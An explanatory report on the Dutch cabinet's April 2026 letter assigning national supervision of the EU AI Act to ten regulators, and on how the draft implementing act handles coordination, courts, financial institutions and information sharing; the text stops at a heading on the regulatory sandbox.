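# The Dutch cabinet's letter on national supervision of the EU AI Act

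## What did the Dutch cabinet have to decide, and how did it reach the letter?

In a letter of 20 April 2026, the Dutch cabinet told the Tweede Kamer, the lower house of parliament, how it plans to organise national supervision of the AI Act, the European Union's law on artificial intelligence. The letter (Kamerstuk 22 112, no. 4318) came from the Ministerie van Economische Zaken en Klimaat (2026), the ministry of economic affairs and climate. State Secretary W.J.M. Aerdts signed it, also on behalf of the state secretaries for the interior and for justice and the ministers of finance, social affairs, health and infrastructure.

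The cabinet proposes to make ten existing national bodies market surveillance authorities, which check whether AI systems on the market and in use comply with the Act and can intervene if they do not. Where a field already has a suitable supervisor, that supervisor would also cover AI. Most other fields would go to the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens (AP), the data protection authority. The AP and the Rijksinspectie Digitale Infrastructuur (RDI), the digital infrastructure inspectorate, would jointly coordinate the work.

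The letter is a Kamerbrief, which the cabinet uses to inform parliament of its plans. It confers no powers. The ten bodies get their formal task only once both houses of parliament have passed an implementing act and that act has taken effect. The cabinet put a draft of the act out for public consultation on 20 April 2026.

### What the AI Act leaves to member states

The AI Act entered into force on 1 August 2024. As an EU regulation, it sets duties that bind companies and public bodies in every member state directly, without national legislation. The Dutch cabinet had to decide who would check compliance with those duties, and the answer depends a good deal on how the Act classifies AI.

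The AI Act regulates AI according to risk. It bans some practices, including manipulative AI and the untargeted scraping of facial images. These bans took effect in February 2025. High-risk systems are legal but must meet requirements such as those on data management and risk management. The requirements apply to providers, who develop a system or put it on the market, and to deployers, who use it professionally.

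An AI system can be high-risk in two ways. Annex I covers AI in products that EU safety law already regulates and that need an outside inspection, such as certain machines and medical devices. Annex III covers about thirty specific uses of AI in eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential public and private services, law enforcement, migration and border control, and justice and democratic processes.

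Transparency duties apply whether or not a system is high-risk. People must be able to know that they are talking to a chatbot, that a system is reading their emotions, or that a video is a deepfake. The last category is general-purpose AI models, which can serve many applications and which other companies build into their own systems.

The European Commission supervises only that last category, the models behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Gemini. It began enforcing the Act's rules on 2 August 2026, as Monterie (2026) reported in *Wat je moet weten van de AI Act en de nieuwe transparantie-eisen*. But *3e advies toezichtsstructuur AI-verordening* (AP and RDI, 2024) points out that national authorities will often supervise the systems that use these models, and can ask the Commission's AI Office for information about a model or for an investigation. Where one provider makes both the model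 and the system, the AI Office can itself act as the market surveillance authority.

Everything else is for the member states. Each of them must arrange the following:

- One or more market surveillance authorities, one of which also serves as the single contact point for the Commission and for anyone in the country with a question about supervision.
- Notifying authorities, which approve and then monitor the outside assessors ("notified bodies") that certify some of the high-risk systems.
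- A public list of fundamental-rights authorities, existing bodies that protect rights such as equal treatment and data protection.
- At least one regulatory sandbox, a scheme in which supervisors advise providers on compliance while a system is still in development.

Member states had until 2 August 2025 to designate market surveillance authorities, according to a letter to parliament from the Ministerie van Economische Zaken (2024), as the ministry was then called. AP and RDI had likewise told the government in May 2024 that member states would have one year from the act's entry into force.

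The AI Act limited the cabinet's choice of supervisors. For AI in Annex I products and AI at financial institutions, the default is the existing supervisor. A member state may deviate if it gives reasons, but the cabinet saw no reason to. For AI in law enforcement, migration and border control, justice and democratic processes, Article 74(8) sets conditions on independence. According to AP and RDI, a member state must choose its data protection authority or another body that meets the conditions of the EU directive on data protection in law enforcement. Article 74(8) also forbids market surveillance that would harm the courts' independence in their judicial work.

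The cabinet therefore had less to decide than the figure of ten authorities suggests. It had to settle coordination between regulators and the supervision of the bans, the transparency duties and the Annex III uses for which the Act does not point to a particular regulator. Those uses are chiefly critical infrastructure, education, employment, public services, emergency calls and biometrics outside policing.

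The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), the joint body of Europe's data protection authorities, called for its own members to help fill such gaps through a prominent role in the new enforcement framework. The EDPB (2024) conceded that some member states had already made their choice.

### The Dutch regulators

No Dutch body was responsible for supervising the AI Act when it arrived, but many had already dealt with AI under older laws. The AP can act against an algorithm that processes personal data unlawfully, and since 2023 it has also coordinated the supervision of algorithms through a separate directorate. The RDI, part of the Ministry of Economic Affairs, supervises algorithms that keep telecom networks stable and safe.

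Five inspectorates supervise product safety: the RDI (radio equipment), the NVWA (food and consumer products), the NLA (labour), the ILT (environment and transport) and the IGJ (health care). The AFM, the financial markets authority, and DNB, the central bank, supervise financial institutions. The AP is the eighth supervisor. The last two of the cabinet's ten supervise the courts: the procurator general at the Supreme Court (PGHR) and the chair of the Administrative Jurisdiction Division of the Council of State (ABRvS).

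The sector supervisors, such as the education and justice inspectorates, are outside the ten. They encounter AI in their own fields but do not become market surveillance authorities for those fields. The consumer and market authority (ACM), also outside the ten, can already step in when a company uses algorithms to mislead consumers.

### Three letters of advice

The three members of the government responsible for economic affairs, digitalisation and legal protection asked the RDI and the AP for joint advice while the EU was still negotiating the Act. They asked the RDI because it chaired the national working group on AI supervision, and the AP because it had a coordinating role on algorithms. The RDI said the working group had more than twenty regulators as members. Computable, a Dutch IT news site, reported that twenty regulators besides the AP and the RDI worked on the second letter.

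They worked together in workshops and knowledge sessions and by exchanging notes, while directors and board members also conferred. Two bodies approved each letter before it went to the government: the Inspectieraad, which is the council of national inspectorates, and the algorithm and AI chamber of the platform on which digital regulators cooperate.

The AP and the RDI were advising on their own future, and both ended up with larger roles, which is a reason to read the advice with some care. But the council of inspectorates also approved the advice, including the conclusion that most sector inspectorates should not get the new powers. The regulators insisted in every letter that new tasks required new money and staff.

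In the first letter, of 7 November 2023, the AP and RDI said they wanted the five existing inspectorates to keep supervising products. For Annex III, they set out two models: give each area to the sector supervisor closest to it, or give all the areas to one broad market surveillance authority that draws on the sector supervisors' knowledge. They did not choose between the two because the text of the Act was not final and several regulators had yet to work out whether the role suited them. They did already propose that the RDI coordinate supervision for products and the AP for Annex III.

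By the second letter, of 16 May 2024, the regulators had chosen the broad model in most areas, largely because market surveillance also covers software suppliers far outside any school or workplace. In the workshops, they had drawn up a sheet for each Annex III category, comparing the candidates' existing goals, mandates and powers with what market surveillance would require. The letter covered Annex III, the banned practices, the fundamental-rights authorities and the sandbox. The bans were the most urgent because they would apply six months after the Act entered into force. When RDI (2024) announced the advice on 12 June, it stressed that decisions had to come soon and that budget and staff had to be available in time.

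The third and last letter followed on 7 November 2024, exactly a year after the first. It covered the remaining topics: Annex I products, the approval of outside assessors, general-purpose models, transparency duties, cooperation between the regulators and Dutch representation in Europe. It also revised the second letter by giving the AFM supervision of the bans on manipulation and exploitation where financial institutions are involved.

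AP and RDI ended by asking the government to give priority to three things: designating market surveillance authorities, above all for the bans; identifying the fundamental-rights authorities that same month; and creating a legal basis for cooperation agreements and information sharing. They left incident reports and reporting duties for later.

### The fundamental-rights authorities

The government met the second of those requests within two weeks. On 19 November 2024 three cabinet members sent the Tweede Kamer a letter, Kamerstuk 22 112, no. 3979. It is easy to confuse with the letter of April 2026, because the two share a dossier number and several of the same bodies appear in both. The 2024 letter identifies bodies that already enforce EU law on fundamental rights, which Article 77 of the Act gives some extra powers. It does not designate any market surveillance authority.

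The Ministerie van Economische Zaken named six:

- the College voor de Rechten van de Mens (CRM), the national human rights institute and equal-treatment body
- the AP, as supervisor of data protection law
- the PGHR
- the chair of the ABRvS
- the board of the Centrale Raad van Beroep, the appeal court for social security and civil-service cases
- the board of the College van Beroep voor het bedrijfsleven, the appeal court for trade and industry

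The AP and the RDI had recommended "at least" the first two. The other four are included because they, not the AP, oversee how courts handle personal data in their judicial work. This arrangement protects the independence of the judiciary.

A fundamental-rights authority can request the documentation of an Annex III high-risk system when it needs this for its own work, and can ask the market surveillance authority to have a system tested. The market surveillance authority must inform the fundamental-rights authority of serious incidents and of systems that endanger fundamental rights, and must work with it on corrective measures. These are powers to gather information, so much of their value depends on there being a market surveillance authority to ask.

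The list missed the Act's deadline of 2 November 2024, though the Commission allowed a few extra weeks. *Akkoord gevraagd op Kamerbrief inzake vaststelling van autoriteiten* (2024), the Ministerie van Economische Zaken's internal note asking the minister to sign the letter, explains that establishing which bodies counted under EU law took longer than expected. The Act does not list the relevant legislation, so two ministries had to make an inventory.

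The ministers expected the new powers to matter from 2 August 2026, when the first high-risk rules were due to apply. At least some of those rules will now apply later. *AP waarschuwt* (Monterie, 2026) gives December 2027 as the start date for the test that certain organisations must carry out before using high-risk AI.

### From promise to decision

The government needed only an inventory and a letter to identify existing bodies, but giving regulators a new task required a cabinet decision and a bill. Neither was in place by the deadline of 2 August 2025. On 29 September 2025, the government promised the Tweede Kamer that it would report once the cabinet had decided.

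The decision reached parliament in April 2026, seventeen months after the last letter of advice. The Ministerie van Economische Zaken en Klimaat explained that the cabinet had chosen to design the system carefully, considering how regulators would work in practice, and had accepted that the implementing act would probably be late. The cabinet had started from the joint advice and adopted most of it. It departed from the advice most clearly on the courts, where the regulators had provisionally proposed the AP to supervise AI in the administration of justice and the cabinet chose the two court supervisors instead.

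The public consultation was also a choice. Civil servants at the Ministerie van Economische Zaken told Aerdts that legislation implementing EU law does not require one, but they thought it desirable because of the public attention to AI. They planned to bring the bill back to her twice, first around the summer for the council of ministers and again after the Council of State, the government's legislative adviser, gave its opinion.

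## Which regulator supervises which AI systems, and why?

In the April letter, the Staatssecretaris van Economische Zaken en Klimaat (2026) gave two main reasons for assigning supervision to existing regulators where possible and otherwise to the AP. Organisations would keep dealing with a regulator they know, and fields without an obvious regulator would not be divided among many.

The table shows how the letter divides supervision of the AI Act among the ten authorities, with the Act's numbering in brackets. A dash means no outside assessor is involved, so there is no notifying authority.

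| Part of the AI Act | Market surveillance authority | Notifying authority |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited practices | AP; AFM for manipulation and exploitation of vulnerabilities by financial institutions | – |
| Annex I: machines (1), personal protective equipment (9) | NVWA for consumer products, NLA for professional ones | Minister of Health (consumer), Minister of Social Affairs (professional) |
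| Annex I: toys (2), gas appliances (10) | NVWA | Minister of Health |
| Annex I: recreational craft (3), cableways (8) | ILT | Minister of Infrastructure |
| Annex I: lifts (4), explosion-proof equipment (5), pressure equipment (7) | NLA | Minister of Social Affairs |
| Annex I: radio equipment (6) | RDI | Minister of Economic Affairs |
| Annex I: medical devices (11), in-vitro diagnostics (12) | IGJ | Minister of Health |
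| Annex III: biometrics (1) | AP | Minister of Economic Affairs |
| Annex III: critical infrastructure (2) | RDI or ILT, depending on the field | – |
| Annex III: education (3), employment (4), access to essential benefits and services (5a), emergency calls and triage (5d), law enforcement (6), migration and border control (7), democratic processes (8b) | AP | – |
| Annex III: credit scoring (5b), pricing of health and life insurance (5c) | AFM and DNB for financial services, AP for the rest | – |
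| Annex III: administration of justice (8a) | PGHR; chair of the ABRvS for that division | – |
| Transparency duties | AP; AFM and DNB for financial institutions | – |

In the Tweede Kamer's list of written questions about the letter, *Inbreng verslag van een schriftelijk overleg* (2026), members of the liberal party VVD complained that the letter describes how supervision is spread across authorities without explaining why. The complaint is only partly fair, because seven of the ten authorities follow from the AI Act's own defaults for products and financial institutions.

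### Products and infrastructure

The rule works best for products. An inspectorate that already supervises lifts can also supervise the AI in them, so the manufacturer deals with one authority instead of two.

Some cases still fall under more than one regulator. AP and RDI gave the example of a machine for professional use, which the NLA supervises. If its AI fails and the machine produces unsafe food, the NVWA is involved too, and the regulators could not yet say which of them would be responsible. They proposed that the RDI take on systems that do not fit within one inspectorate's field, noting that it would need powers to do so. The cabinet's letter does not include this role.

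The row for machines may also change, because the AI omnibus, *Digitale omnibus inzake AI* (Europees Parlement en Raad, 2026), amends the EU's machinery regulation as well as the AI Act.

The table covers only section A of Annex I. Section B lists laws on subjects such as road vehicles, railways and aviation. The AI Act does not apply directly to products covered by these laws, but the Commission will take the Act's requirements into account when it makes further rules for them. AP and RDI expected the ILT to supervise all of section B except civil aviation security, for which they still had to find out whether a suitable authority existed.

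For critical infrastructure, the letter makes the choice between the RDI and the ILT depend on "the domain". The AP and the RDI had advised that the ILT should usually supervise road traffic and water supply, and that the RDI should usually supervise digital infrastructure, gas, heating and electricity, with the two consulting each other on borderline cases. They also warned that the AI Act defines critical infrastructure differently from other EU security laws, so some of the infrastructure covered by those laws can use AI without meeting the high-risk requirements.

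### Why the AP and not the nearest inspectorate?

For most of Annex III, the obvious alternative was to let each inspectorate supervise AI in its own field, with the education inspectorate covering schools and the labour inspectorate covering workplaces. This has clear advantages, because inspectors know these places and see what goes wrong when people use a system. Schools and employers also know the inspectors, and the cabinet uses the same argument for leaving banks with their existing supervisors. The cabinet accepts that supervisors need to know the setting in which people use a system, so it expects cooperation agreements with the inspectorates.

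In their advice of May 2024, AP and RDI agreed that the inspectorates have a good view of how AI is used, but objected that market surveillance covers the whole supply chain, including the provider, importer, distributor and deployer. It often focuses mainly on the provider, and a company that sells grading software to schools may be far outside the education inspectorate's field. To supervise that company, the inspectorate would need the powers of a market surveillance authority, including the power to have a system taken off the market.

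The inspectorate would also need to assess risks to fundamental rights in general, such as equal treatment, privacy and legal protection, but its current work deals with only some of these. Every inspectorate would need a similarly expanded mandate and its own AI specialists, which would be expensive.

In an example from the third letter of advice, nearly every secondary school in the Netherlands uses the same AI system to assess pupils, and the system turns out to break the product rules and may discriminate. A market surveillance authority can tell the producer to recall and repair the system, and can restrict its sale and use until it is repaired. An inspectorate that supervises only schools would have to approach them one by one. But the AP would still need the education inspectorate, because a sudden restriction could disrupt teaching across the country.

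The argument for choosing the AP is weaker where an inspectorate already does market surveillance, because that inspectorate does not lack experience with supply chains. The NLA does market surveillance for lifts and pressure equipment, yet the AP gets supervision of AI for recruitment and personnel management. The IGJ does it for medical devices, yet the AP gets supervision of AI for emergency calls and triage, where the AP and RDI saw risks to health as well as to fundamental rights. The remaining reasons for choosing the AP in these two areas are its knowledge of fundamental rights and the savings from building AI expertise in one place.

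The AP already supervises many providers and users of AI, including IT companies, under data protection law, and its algorithm directorate has been learning to spot risks to fundamental rights. But market surveillance will be new to the AP, the AFM and DNB.

Even a regulator that knows its sector well has much to learn about supervising AI. The AFM's *Uitvoeringstoets inzake Uitvoeringswet AI-verordening* (2026), an assessment of whether it can carry out its tasks under the draft act, concludes that the AFM's existing product supervision offers almost nothing to build on for credit scoring. If nearly every regulator has to build new expertise, it makes sense to do so once for most of Annex III. This is a good argument for having one broad regulator, but a weaker one for choosing the AP.

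For law enforcement, migration and democratic processes, the Act's conditions on independence left the cabinet little choice, and the AP already meets them.

### Bans and transparency duties

The cabinet also wants to keep supervision of the bans together at the AP, because manipulation can happen in any field, including those without a supervisor, and often involves personal data. The AFM is an exception because it already enforces rules that protect consumers from manipulation and exploitation by financial institutions.

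AP and RDI considered dividing supervision of the transparency rules in the same way as supervision of high-risk AI. They rejected this because many of the systems covered by those rules are not high-risk. Some systems fall under several areas, while others, such as a municipality's chatbot, an image generator or the software behind a deepfake, may fall outside both annexes. A division by area would therefore still have required an extra regulator for systems that fit no area.

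High-risk rules require providers to control dangers to health, safety and fundamental rights, while transparency rules ensure people know what they are dealing with. The cabinet added that supervising the two sets of rules takes different technical knowledge. The AP and RDI thought a single supervisor would give companies more legal certainty. They chose the AP partly because the duties on emotion recognition and biometric categorisation are close to data protection law.

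Some overlap remains even with a single supervisor. The ACM supervises online platforms under the EU's Digital Services Act, and the media authority, the Commissariaat voor de Media, supervises broadcasters and video platforms. A misleading deepfake could concern both of them and the AP.

### Credit scoring at a bank and at an energy supplier

Financial institutions are the largest exception to the AP's role. According to the AP and RDI, the AI Act overlaps with financial law, and on some points an institution that follows the financial rules also counts as complying with the Act. They concluded that the two sets of rules work well together only if the same regulators apply both.

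When a bank uses AI to decide whether a customer can have a loan, that AI is high-risk under point 5(b) of Annex III. The letter assigns its supervision to "AFM and DNB" without dividing the work between them. As the AFM understands the draft act, the division depends on who licensed the company. DNB licenses banks, so it would supervise the bank's scoring model. The AFM would supervise the models of the lenders it licenses.

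The bank would still deal with the AFM. If it puts a chatbot on its loan page, the AFM would check that customers know they are talking to a machine. The AFM would also act if the system manipulated them. If the bank uses AI to select job applicants, the AP would supervise that system.

An energy supplier might score new customers before deciding whether to ask them for a deposit. It may use the same kind of model, but it does not provide a financial service, so the AP would supervise the scoring model, any chatbot and compliance with the bans.

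It is less clear who would supervise a software company that sells the scoring model to both a bank and a company outside the financial sector. The advice assigns the financial supervisors AI whose supply or use is directly connected to financial services, and suggests the AP for scores that companies develop and use outside the financial sector. A model that an outside company develops for a bank partly fits both categories. The AP and RDI left the exact boundary to the financial supervisors.

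The regulator responsible for a system can also change. The AFM expected to start supervising providers of short-term credit in November 2026, when new EU rules on consumer credit take effect. The AFM, rather than the AP, would then presumably supervise their scoring models.

The AFM objects to dividing supervision by licence. Dutch financial supervision is normally divided by role. The AFM supervises how companies treat their customers, and DNB supervises whether they are financially sound. Under the draft, DNB would judge whether a bank treats consumers properly when it uses a scoring model. The AFM wants both regulators to supervise the bans and the high-risk rules, each from its own role. The AFM has an interest in gaining more responsibility, but its objection is sound, because the main risk of a faulty credit score is to the person who is refused a loan.

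In its response to the draft act, *Consultatiereactie* (2026), the Dutch banks' association NVB asked why the AP should supervise AI for personnel management at banks when the AFM and DNB know the sector. The reason is that the AFM and DNB's role depends on a link to financial services. Choosing a new employee is not a financial service, and a bank does it in much the same way as any other employer.

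### The courts

The AP and the RDI provisionally proposed that the AP supervise AI used by the courts, but added that someone still had to work out what judicial independence would require. The cabinet split point 8 of Annex III, leaving AI used in democratic processes with the AP and assigning the courts' own AI to the two court supervisors.

Point 8(a) covers AI that helps judges to research and interpret facts and law, and to apply the law to a case. A regulator that examines such a system comes close to examining how judges reach their decisions. Article 74(8) sets limits because a regulator that could also order changes or impose fines might influence those decisions.

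The procurator general at the Supreme Court (PGHR) would supervise AI systems in the district courts, the courts of appeal, the Supreme Court, the two specialised appeal courts and the procurator general's office. The chair of the Administrative Jurisdiction Division (ABRvS) would supervise those in that division. Both already supervise data protection in the courts, so the choice also follows the cabinet's general rule. The drawback is that each would partly supervise their own organisation.

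The draft act, *Uitvoeringswet verordening artificiële intelligentie* (2026), gives both court supervisors much weaker powers than the other authorities. Its chapter on enforcement, which covers orders and fines, does not apply to them.

The draft also sets up a separate route for complaints about the courts under the PGHR. Anyone who believes a court has broken the AI Act in its judicial work can ask the procurator general to have the Supreme Court investigate, unless the complaint concerns the content of a ruling. The procurator general can reject a request that is clearly unfounded or far too late, and can start a case without a complaint. The Supreme Court then decides whether the court broke the Act and gives written reasons.

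Point 8(a) also covers similar AI in alternative dispute resolution, such as mediation, but the draft assigns supervision only for the AI systems "of" the named courts. That wording seems to leave AI in mediation without a supervisor.

### Who approves the outside assessors

For products, the cabinet keeps the existing notifying authorities. These are usually ministers, with inspectorate officials doing the work. The AP and RDI had also wanted the RDI to handle assessors who apply only under the AI Act or whose work covers several fields, but the letter does not provide for this.

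Of the areas in Annex III, only biometrics needs a notifying authority, because providers in the other areas may assess their own systems. The Minister of Economic Affairs takes on this role, and RDI officials carry it out. The draft makes an exception for biometric systems intended for law enforcement, immigration or asylum authorities. Under the AI Act, the market surveillance authority acts as the outside assessor for those systems, and in the Netherlands that would be the AP.

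### Where the advice, the letter and the draft act differ

The cabinet did not list its departures from the advice, and members of the PRO party asked it to name and explain each one. The letter does cite the requirement of independence for the change on the courts. Most of the other differences concern financial institutions, and several are between the letter and the draft act, although the cabinet published both on the same day.

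| Subject | Joint advice | Letter | Draft Article 2.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI used by the courts | AP, provisionally | PGHR and chair of the ABRvS | Same as the letter |
| Bans, financial institutions | AFM for manipulation and exploitation | AFM for manipulation and exploitation, AP for the rest | AP, AFM and DNB, not yet divided |
| Transparency, financial institutions | AFM/DNB, except for emotion recognition and biometric categorisation | AFM and DNB | AFM, with no role for DNB |
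| Critical infrastructure | RDI or ILT | RDI or ILT | The ministers responsible for the RDI and the ILT |
| AI literacy of staff | No supervisor named | No supervisor named | AP, AFM and DNB |

The draft may simply be more accurate than the letter on transparency. The cabinet wanted to follow the existing supervision of the information that financial companies give their customers, which fits the AFM's role better than DNB's. The AFM expects to check its own roughly 6,600 licence holders and about 340 banks, insurers and pension funds licensed by DNB.

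The Dutch Banking Association (NVB) found the explanatory memorandum's reasons for choosing the financial markets regulator (AFM) partly unclear. It could not tell whether the AFM would supervise everything a financial institution does or only its financial services. A bank's chatbot for job applicants, for example, could fall under either the AFM or the data protection authority (AP).

In the draft, the AFM expects to supervise four of the bans at financial institutions, while the letter mentions two. The AFM and DNB would share supervision of certain forms of profiling, risk assessment and crime prediction.

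Article 2.2 leaves the limits to a ministerial regulation and does not contain this division itself. The regulation can restrict each authority to certain categories of "operators", the Act's term for providers, deployers and other companies in the supply chain. Read literally, this allows supervision to be divided by type of company but not by type of ban. A ministerial regulation must also divide supervision of credit scoring between the AFM, DNB and the AP, and of critical infrastructure between the two ministers. According to the NVB, the memorandum acknowledges that the areas are not always clearly separated.

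Article 2.2 of the draft does not name all ten authorities. The RDI and the ILT are part of ministries, so the draft names their ministers instead. The product inspectorates' tasks under Annex I are in amendments to five existing laws, on consumer goods, telecommunications, cableways, medical devices and recreational craft. The recreational craft amendment seems to contain a mistake, because it defines high-risk AI in boats by referring to point 8 of Annex I, which covers cableways, instead of point 3, which covers boats.

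## How are ten regulators meant to apply one law consistently?

Because the draft act divides supervision of credit scoring by licence, the AFM and DNB will apply the same rules to different lenders. The AFM told the finance minister that it and DNB must agree on which systems fall under the AI Act and which are high-risk, because banks, insurers and pension funds will deal with both regulators. It added that when a bank breaks a rule the AFM supervises, an AI system that DNB supervises may be the cause.

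With ten authorities, there are many such borders. In the Tweede Kamer's list of written questions, members of the social-liberal D66, the VVD, the Christian democratic CDA and the right-wing JA21 all asked how the cabinet would keep supervision uniform. The section for the state secretary's answers is empty, but the draft act and the regulators' advice answer some of the questions.

### The contact point

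The April letter, *Nieuwe Commissievoorstellen en initiatieven van de lidstaten van de Europese Unie* (Staatssecretaris van Economische Zaken en Klimaat, 2026), makes the RDI the country's single contact point. Companies and citizens can therefore start with the RDI, which partly answers the CDA's question of how they will know which regulator to approach.

The contact point will also receive complaints that no Dutch regulator can handle. A company that builds its product on someone else's general-purpose model can complain that the model's provider is breaking the Act, and the contact point should then pass the complaint to the Commission's AI Office. AP and RDI asked the ministries to find out whether passing on these complaints needs a separate basis in Dutch law. The draft act's chapter on cooperation deals only with exchanges between Dutch bodies.

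Article 2.3 of the draft names the Minister of Economic Affairs as the contact point, not the RDI. The two texts probably describe the same arrangement, in which the minister would hold the formal role and the RDI would do the work, as with the approval of assessors for biometric systems.

The same substitution appears in the article on coordination, where it matters more because the AP, an independent authority, will have a member of the government as its formal partner.

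### What the coordinators can do

Article 5.4 of the *Uitvoeringswet verordening artificiële intelligentie* makes the minister and the AP jointly responsible for coordinating supervision in the Netherlands, contributing to consistent application across the EU, and helping the other authorities build expertise and technical infrastructure. They must set out in a protocol how they will work together.

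D66 asked what instruments the AP and the RDI would have, and suggested joint enforcement frameworks, guidelines on interpretation and a shared supervision agenda. JA21 asked how the two could compel the other authorities to coordinate. Article 5.4 gives them no power to do so. The two coordinators could write guidelines, but the article does not oblige other authorities to follow them.

This is close to what the regulators had asked for. In their first letter of advice, they wanted coordination to "facilitate" and the responsible authority to lead any use of powers under the Act. An authority can hardly leave a decision to another authority when it is legally responsible for that decision itself.

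The coordinators may have more influence through their expertise. Article 5.4 lets them develop knowledge and infrastructure and share them with the other market surveillance authorities. AP and RDI expected every product inspectorate to know enough to judge the effects of AI in its own field, and to turn to the RDI for specialist questions. Inspectorates that consult the same specialists are more likely to reach the same conclusions.

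The advice had proposed that the RDI build expertise in AI and product safety, and the AP in AI and fundamental rights. The draft does not divide the work this way, so the two will have to do so in their protocol. It also offers shared expertise only to market surveillance authorities, while the advice proposed that the sector supervisors benefit too, including through staff exchanges.

The advice also proposed a national secretariat, run by the AP and the RDI, to prepare the Dutch contribution to the AI Board, where member states work together on applying the Act. The regulators wanted the secretariat to have a legal basis so that all of them would be involved. Article 5.4 includes only a general task of contributing to consistency in the EU.

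### Protocols and data sharing

Chapter 5 of the draft treats each group of authorities differently:

| Article | Who it covers | Agreements | Information |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.1 | Market surveillance and notifying authorities | One compulsory protocol, which must cover the reading of the Act's terms | They may share what they need for their AI Act tasks |
| 5.2 | Market surveillance authorities and other public bodies that supervise or investigate crimes | None required | They may share if a ministerial regulation names the bodies on both sides |
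| 5.3 | Fundamental-rights authorities | One or more protocols, where necessary, with each other and with the authorities in 5.1 | They may share with each other, including personal data |
| 5.4 | The minister and the AP, as coordinators | A protocol on their cooperation | They may make expertise and infrastructure available |

The draft addresses the concern that regulators will interpret the law differently mainly through a compulsory protocol under Article 5.1. The authorities must agree on interpretations that are as uniform as possible and publish the protocol in the Staatscourant, the government gazette. The article applies to every market surveillance authority, so the two court supervisors must take part too.

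Agreement among Dutch regulators is not enough for companies that work across borders. The NVB wrote in its consultation response that the proposal paid little attention to cooperation with European bodies such as the AI Office and the European Central Bank. It also warned that national regulators might interpret the rules differently from the Commission when a bank uses a general-purpose model for a high-risk purpose.

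Article 5.2 falls furthest short of the advice. It covers sector supervisors such as the education inspectorate, and although its title mentions "cooperation", it deals only with sharing information. AP and RDI had argued that these supervisors most needed a firm legal basis for cooperation, because they work largely outside the AI Act and the EU regulation on market surveillance. The draft requires the authorities that already share a legal framework to make agreements, but leaves agreements with the sector supervisors optional.

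The regulators had asked for a broad legal basis for one agreement among all of them, with bilateral agreements where two regulators share a field. They wanted the general agreement to cover incidents, risk warnings, ongoing investigations and overlapping powers, partly so that companies would not receive the same request for information twice. They also wanted sector supervisors to have a say in market surveillance priorities. The protocol under Article 5.1 may cover such subjects, but it only has to cover how the regulators interpret terms.

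Sharing information also raises a problem of confidentiality. According to the AFM, the explanatory memorandum relies on the confidentiality rule in general administrative law, while financial supervision law binds the AFM to a stricter one. The AFM wants the stricter rule to apply to what it learns under the AI Act. It also wants permission to use that information in its other supervision and to share it with foreign regulators under certain conditions. The NVB worries that criminals could adapt their behaviour if details of the systems banks use to detect money laundering leaked.

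These concerns are reasonable, but stricter secrecy may make it harder for regulators to compare cases, which they need to do to check whether they are applying the same rule in the same way.

### When two regulators disagree

The regulators' example of the faulty assessment system in secondary schools shows why these agreements matter. Suppose an education inspector notices that the system gives some groups of pupils lower marks than their work deserves. The inspectorate can pass this on to the AP under Article 5.2 only if a ministerial regulation names both.

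The AP then investigates the producer, finds that the system breaks the Act's requirements, and prepares to order a recall and restrict the system's use. If the system may discriminate, the national human rights institute (CRM) also becomes involved as a fundamental-rights authority.

Before the AP acts, the education inspectorate needs to know when the order will take effect, which schools it will affect and how long the repair will take. It also needs to know whether the marks pupils have already received are reliable. Schools may have only days to find another way to assess pupils, perhaps shortly before exams.

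The AP and the inspectorate could easily disagree about timing. The AP has good reason to stop the system at once, because every further assessment may harm a pupil, but the inspectorate has good reason to ask for a delay if schools cannot assess anyone without the system. AP and RDI concluded that the AP and the inspectorate should design the intervention together, so that teaching can continue while the AP brings the risk under control. They did not explain what should happen if that is impossible.

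They could also disagree about whether the system is defective or schools are using it carelessly. If the schools are at fault, the AP could act against them as deployers under the AI Act, and the inspectorate could act against them under education law. The advice of May 2024 proposed using protocols to decide in advance which regulator is best placed to step in.

JA21 asked how the cabinet would settle disputes between regulators and which would lead when their powers overlap. The draft's chapters on designation, enforcement, cooperation and organisation do not give anyone the power to settle such a dispute. In the school case, the AP would decide about the AI system and the inspectorate about its own measures against schools, and neither could overrule the other.

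Ministers can prevent some disputes through the regulation that will divide shared fields between authorities. The Minister of Economic Affairs can also issue policy rules on how the AP applies the chapters on cooperation and innovation, and the Minister of Finance can do the same for the AFM and DNB. But these rules are general and do not allow a minister to decide a particular dispute.

The advice left disputes to the regulators. They could agree to announce planned interventions in time, consult each other and follow a fixed procedure when they disagree. The AP and RDI noted that the regulators have different legal foundations, which limits how they can resolve their differences. An outside arbiter would fit badly with the AP's independence, so such a procedure is probably the most the cabinet can ask for, though it could have made one compulsory. Members of PRO raised the opposite danger,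 that regulators would hesitate to act where their fields meet, and asked whether the regulators would consult each other regularly.

### Two kinds of supervision inside the AP

The AP also has two supervisory roles within its own organisation. The school system processes pupils' personal data, so the AP could investigate it under data protection law as well as under the AI Act. The cabinet wants the two kinds of supervision to be independent of each other and have equal standing.

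Article 6.1 requires the AP to put one board member, who cannot be the chair, in charge of its work under the AI Act. The board can take a decision in this field only if that member votes for it, so the member has a veto but still needs the board's support.

The AP must also separate the staff who work on the AI Act from those who do its other work, though the two groups can still share management and support services. The AP's advisory council will also advise on trustworthy AI, which includes health, safety and support for innovation as well as fundamental rights.

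The AP had asked for its new task to be separately recognisable within the organisation, as its coordination of algorithm supervision already is. In their advice of May 2024, the AP and RDI explained that the AI Act builds on product safety law, which involves a different way of working from data protection. The AP also wanted to look for benefits from combining the two kinds of work, for instance in handling complaints.

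The advice did not mention a veto, and the cabinet's letter announces one without giving a specific reason. One likely purpose is to stop the AP from treating the AI Act as an extension of privacy law. But the veto covers only decisions under the AI Act, so the AP could still act against the school system under data protection law even if the responsible board member preferred to give the producer time to repair it.

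The CDA asked how this arrangement would work in practice. The NVB objected that companies cannot always tell whether the AP is acting as privacy regulator, market surveillance authority or coordinator. The NVB expects the AP to matter most to banks in another role, as a fundamental-rights authority that can request information through the AFM or DNB when it suspects discrimination. Having a separate board member gives companies a contact for the AI Act, but does not make clear in which role the AP is writing to them.

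Article 6.2 gives the minister some influence over the AP's new work. The minister can specify what information the AP must provide, and can issue policy rules on cooperation, the sandbox and tests of AI systems in real conditions, after consulting the Minister of Justice and Security. This departs from the existing law on the AP. The policy rules cannot cover the chapter on enforcement, so the minister cannot use them to tell the AP when to impose a fine.

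None of this applies to fields where the AI Act sets conditions on independence, such as law enforcement and migration. Elsewhere, the AP is in an awkward position because the minister is its equal partner in coordination but can also issue policy rules on how the AP does its share of that work.

### One sandbox for every sector

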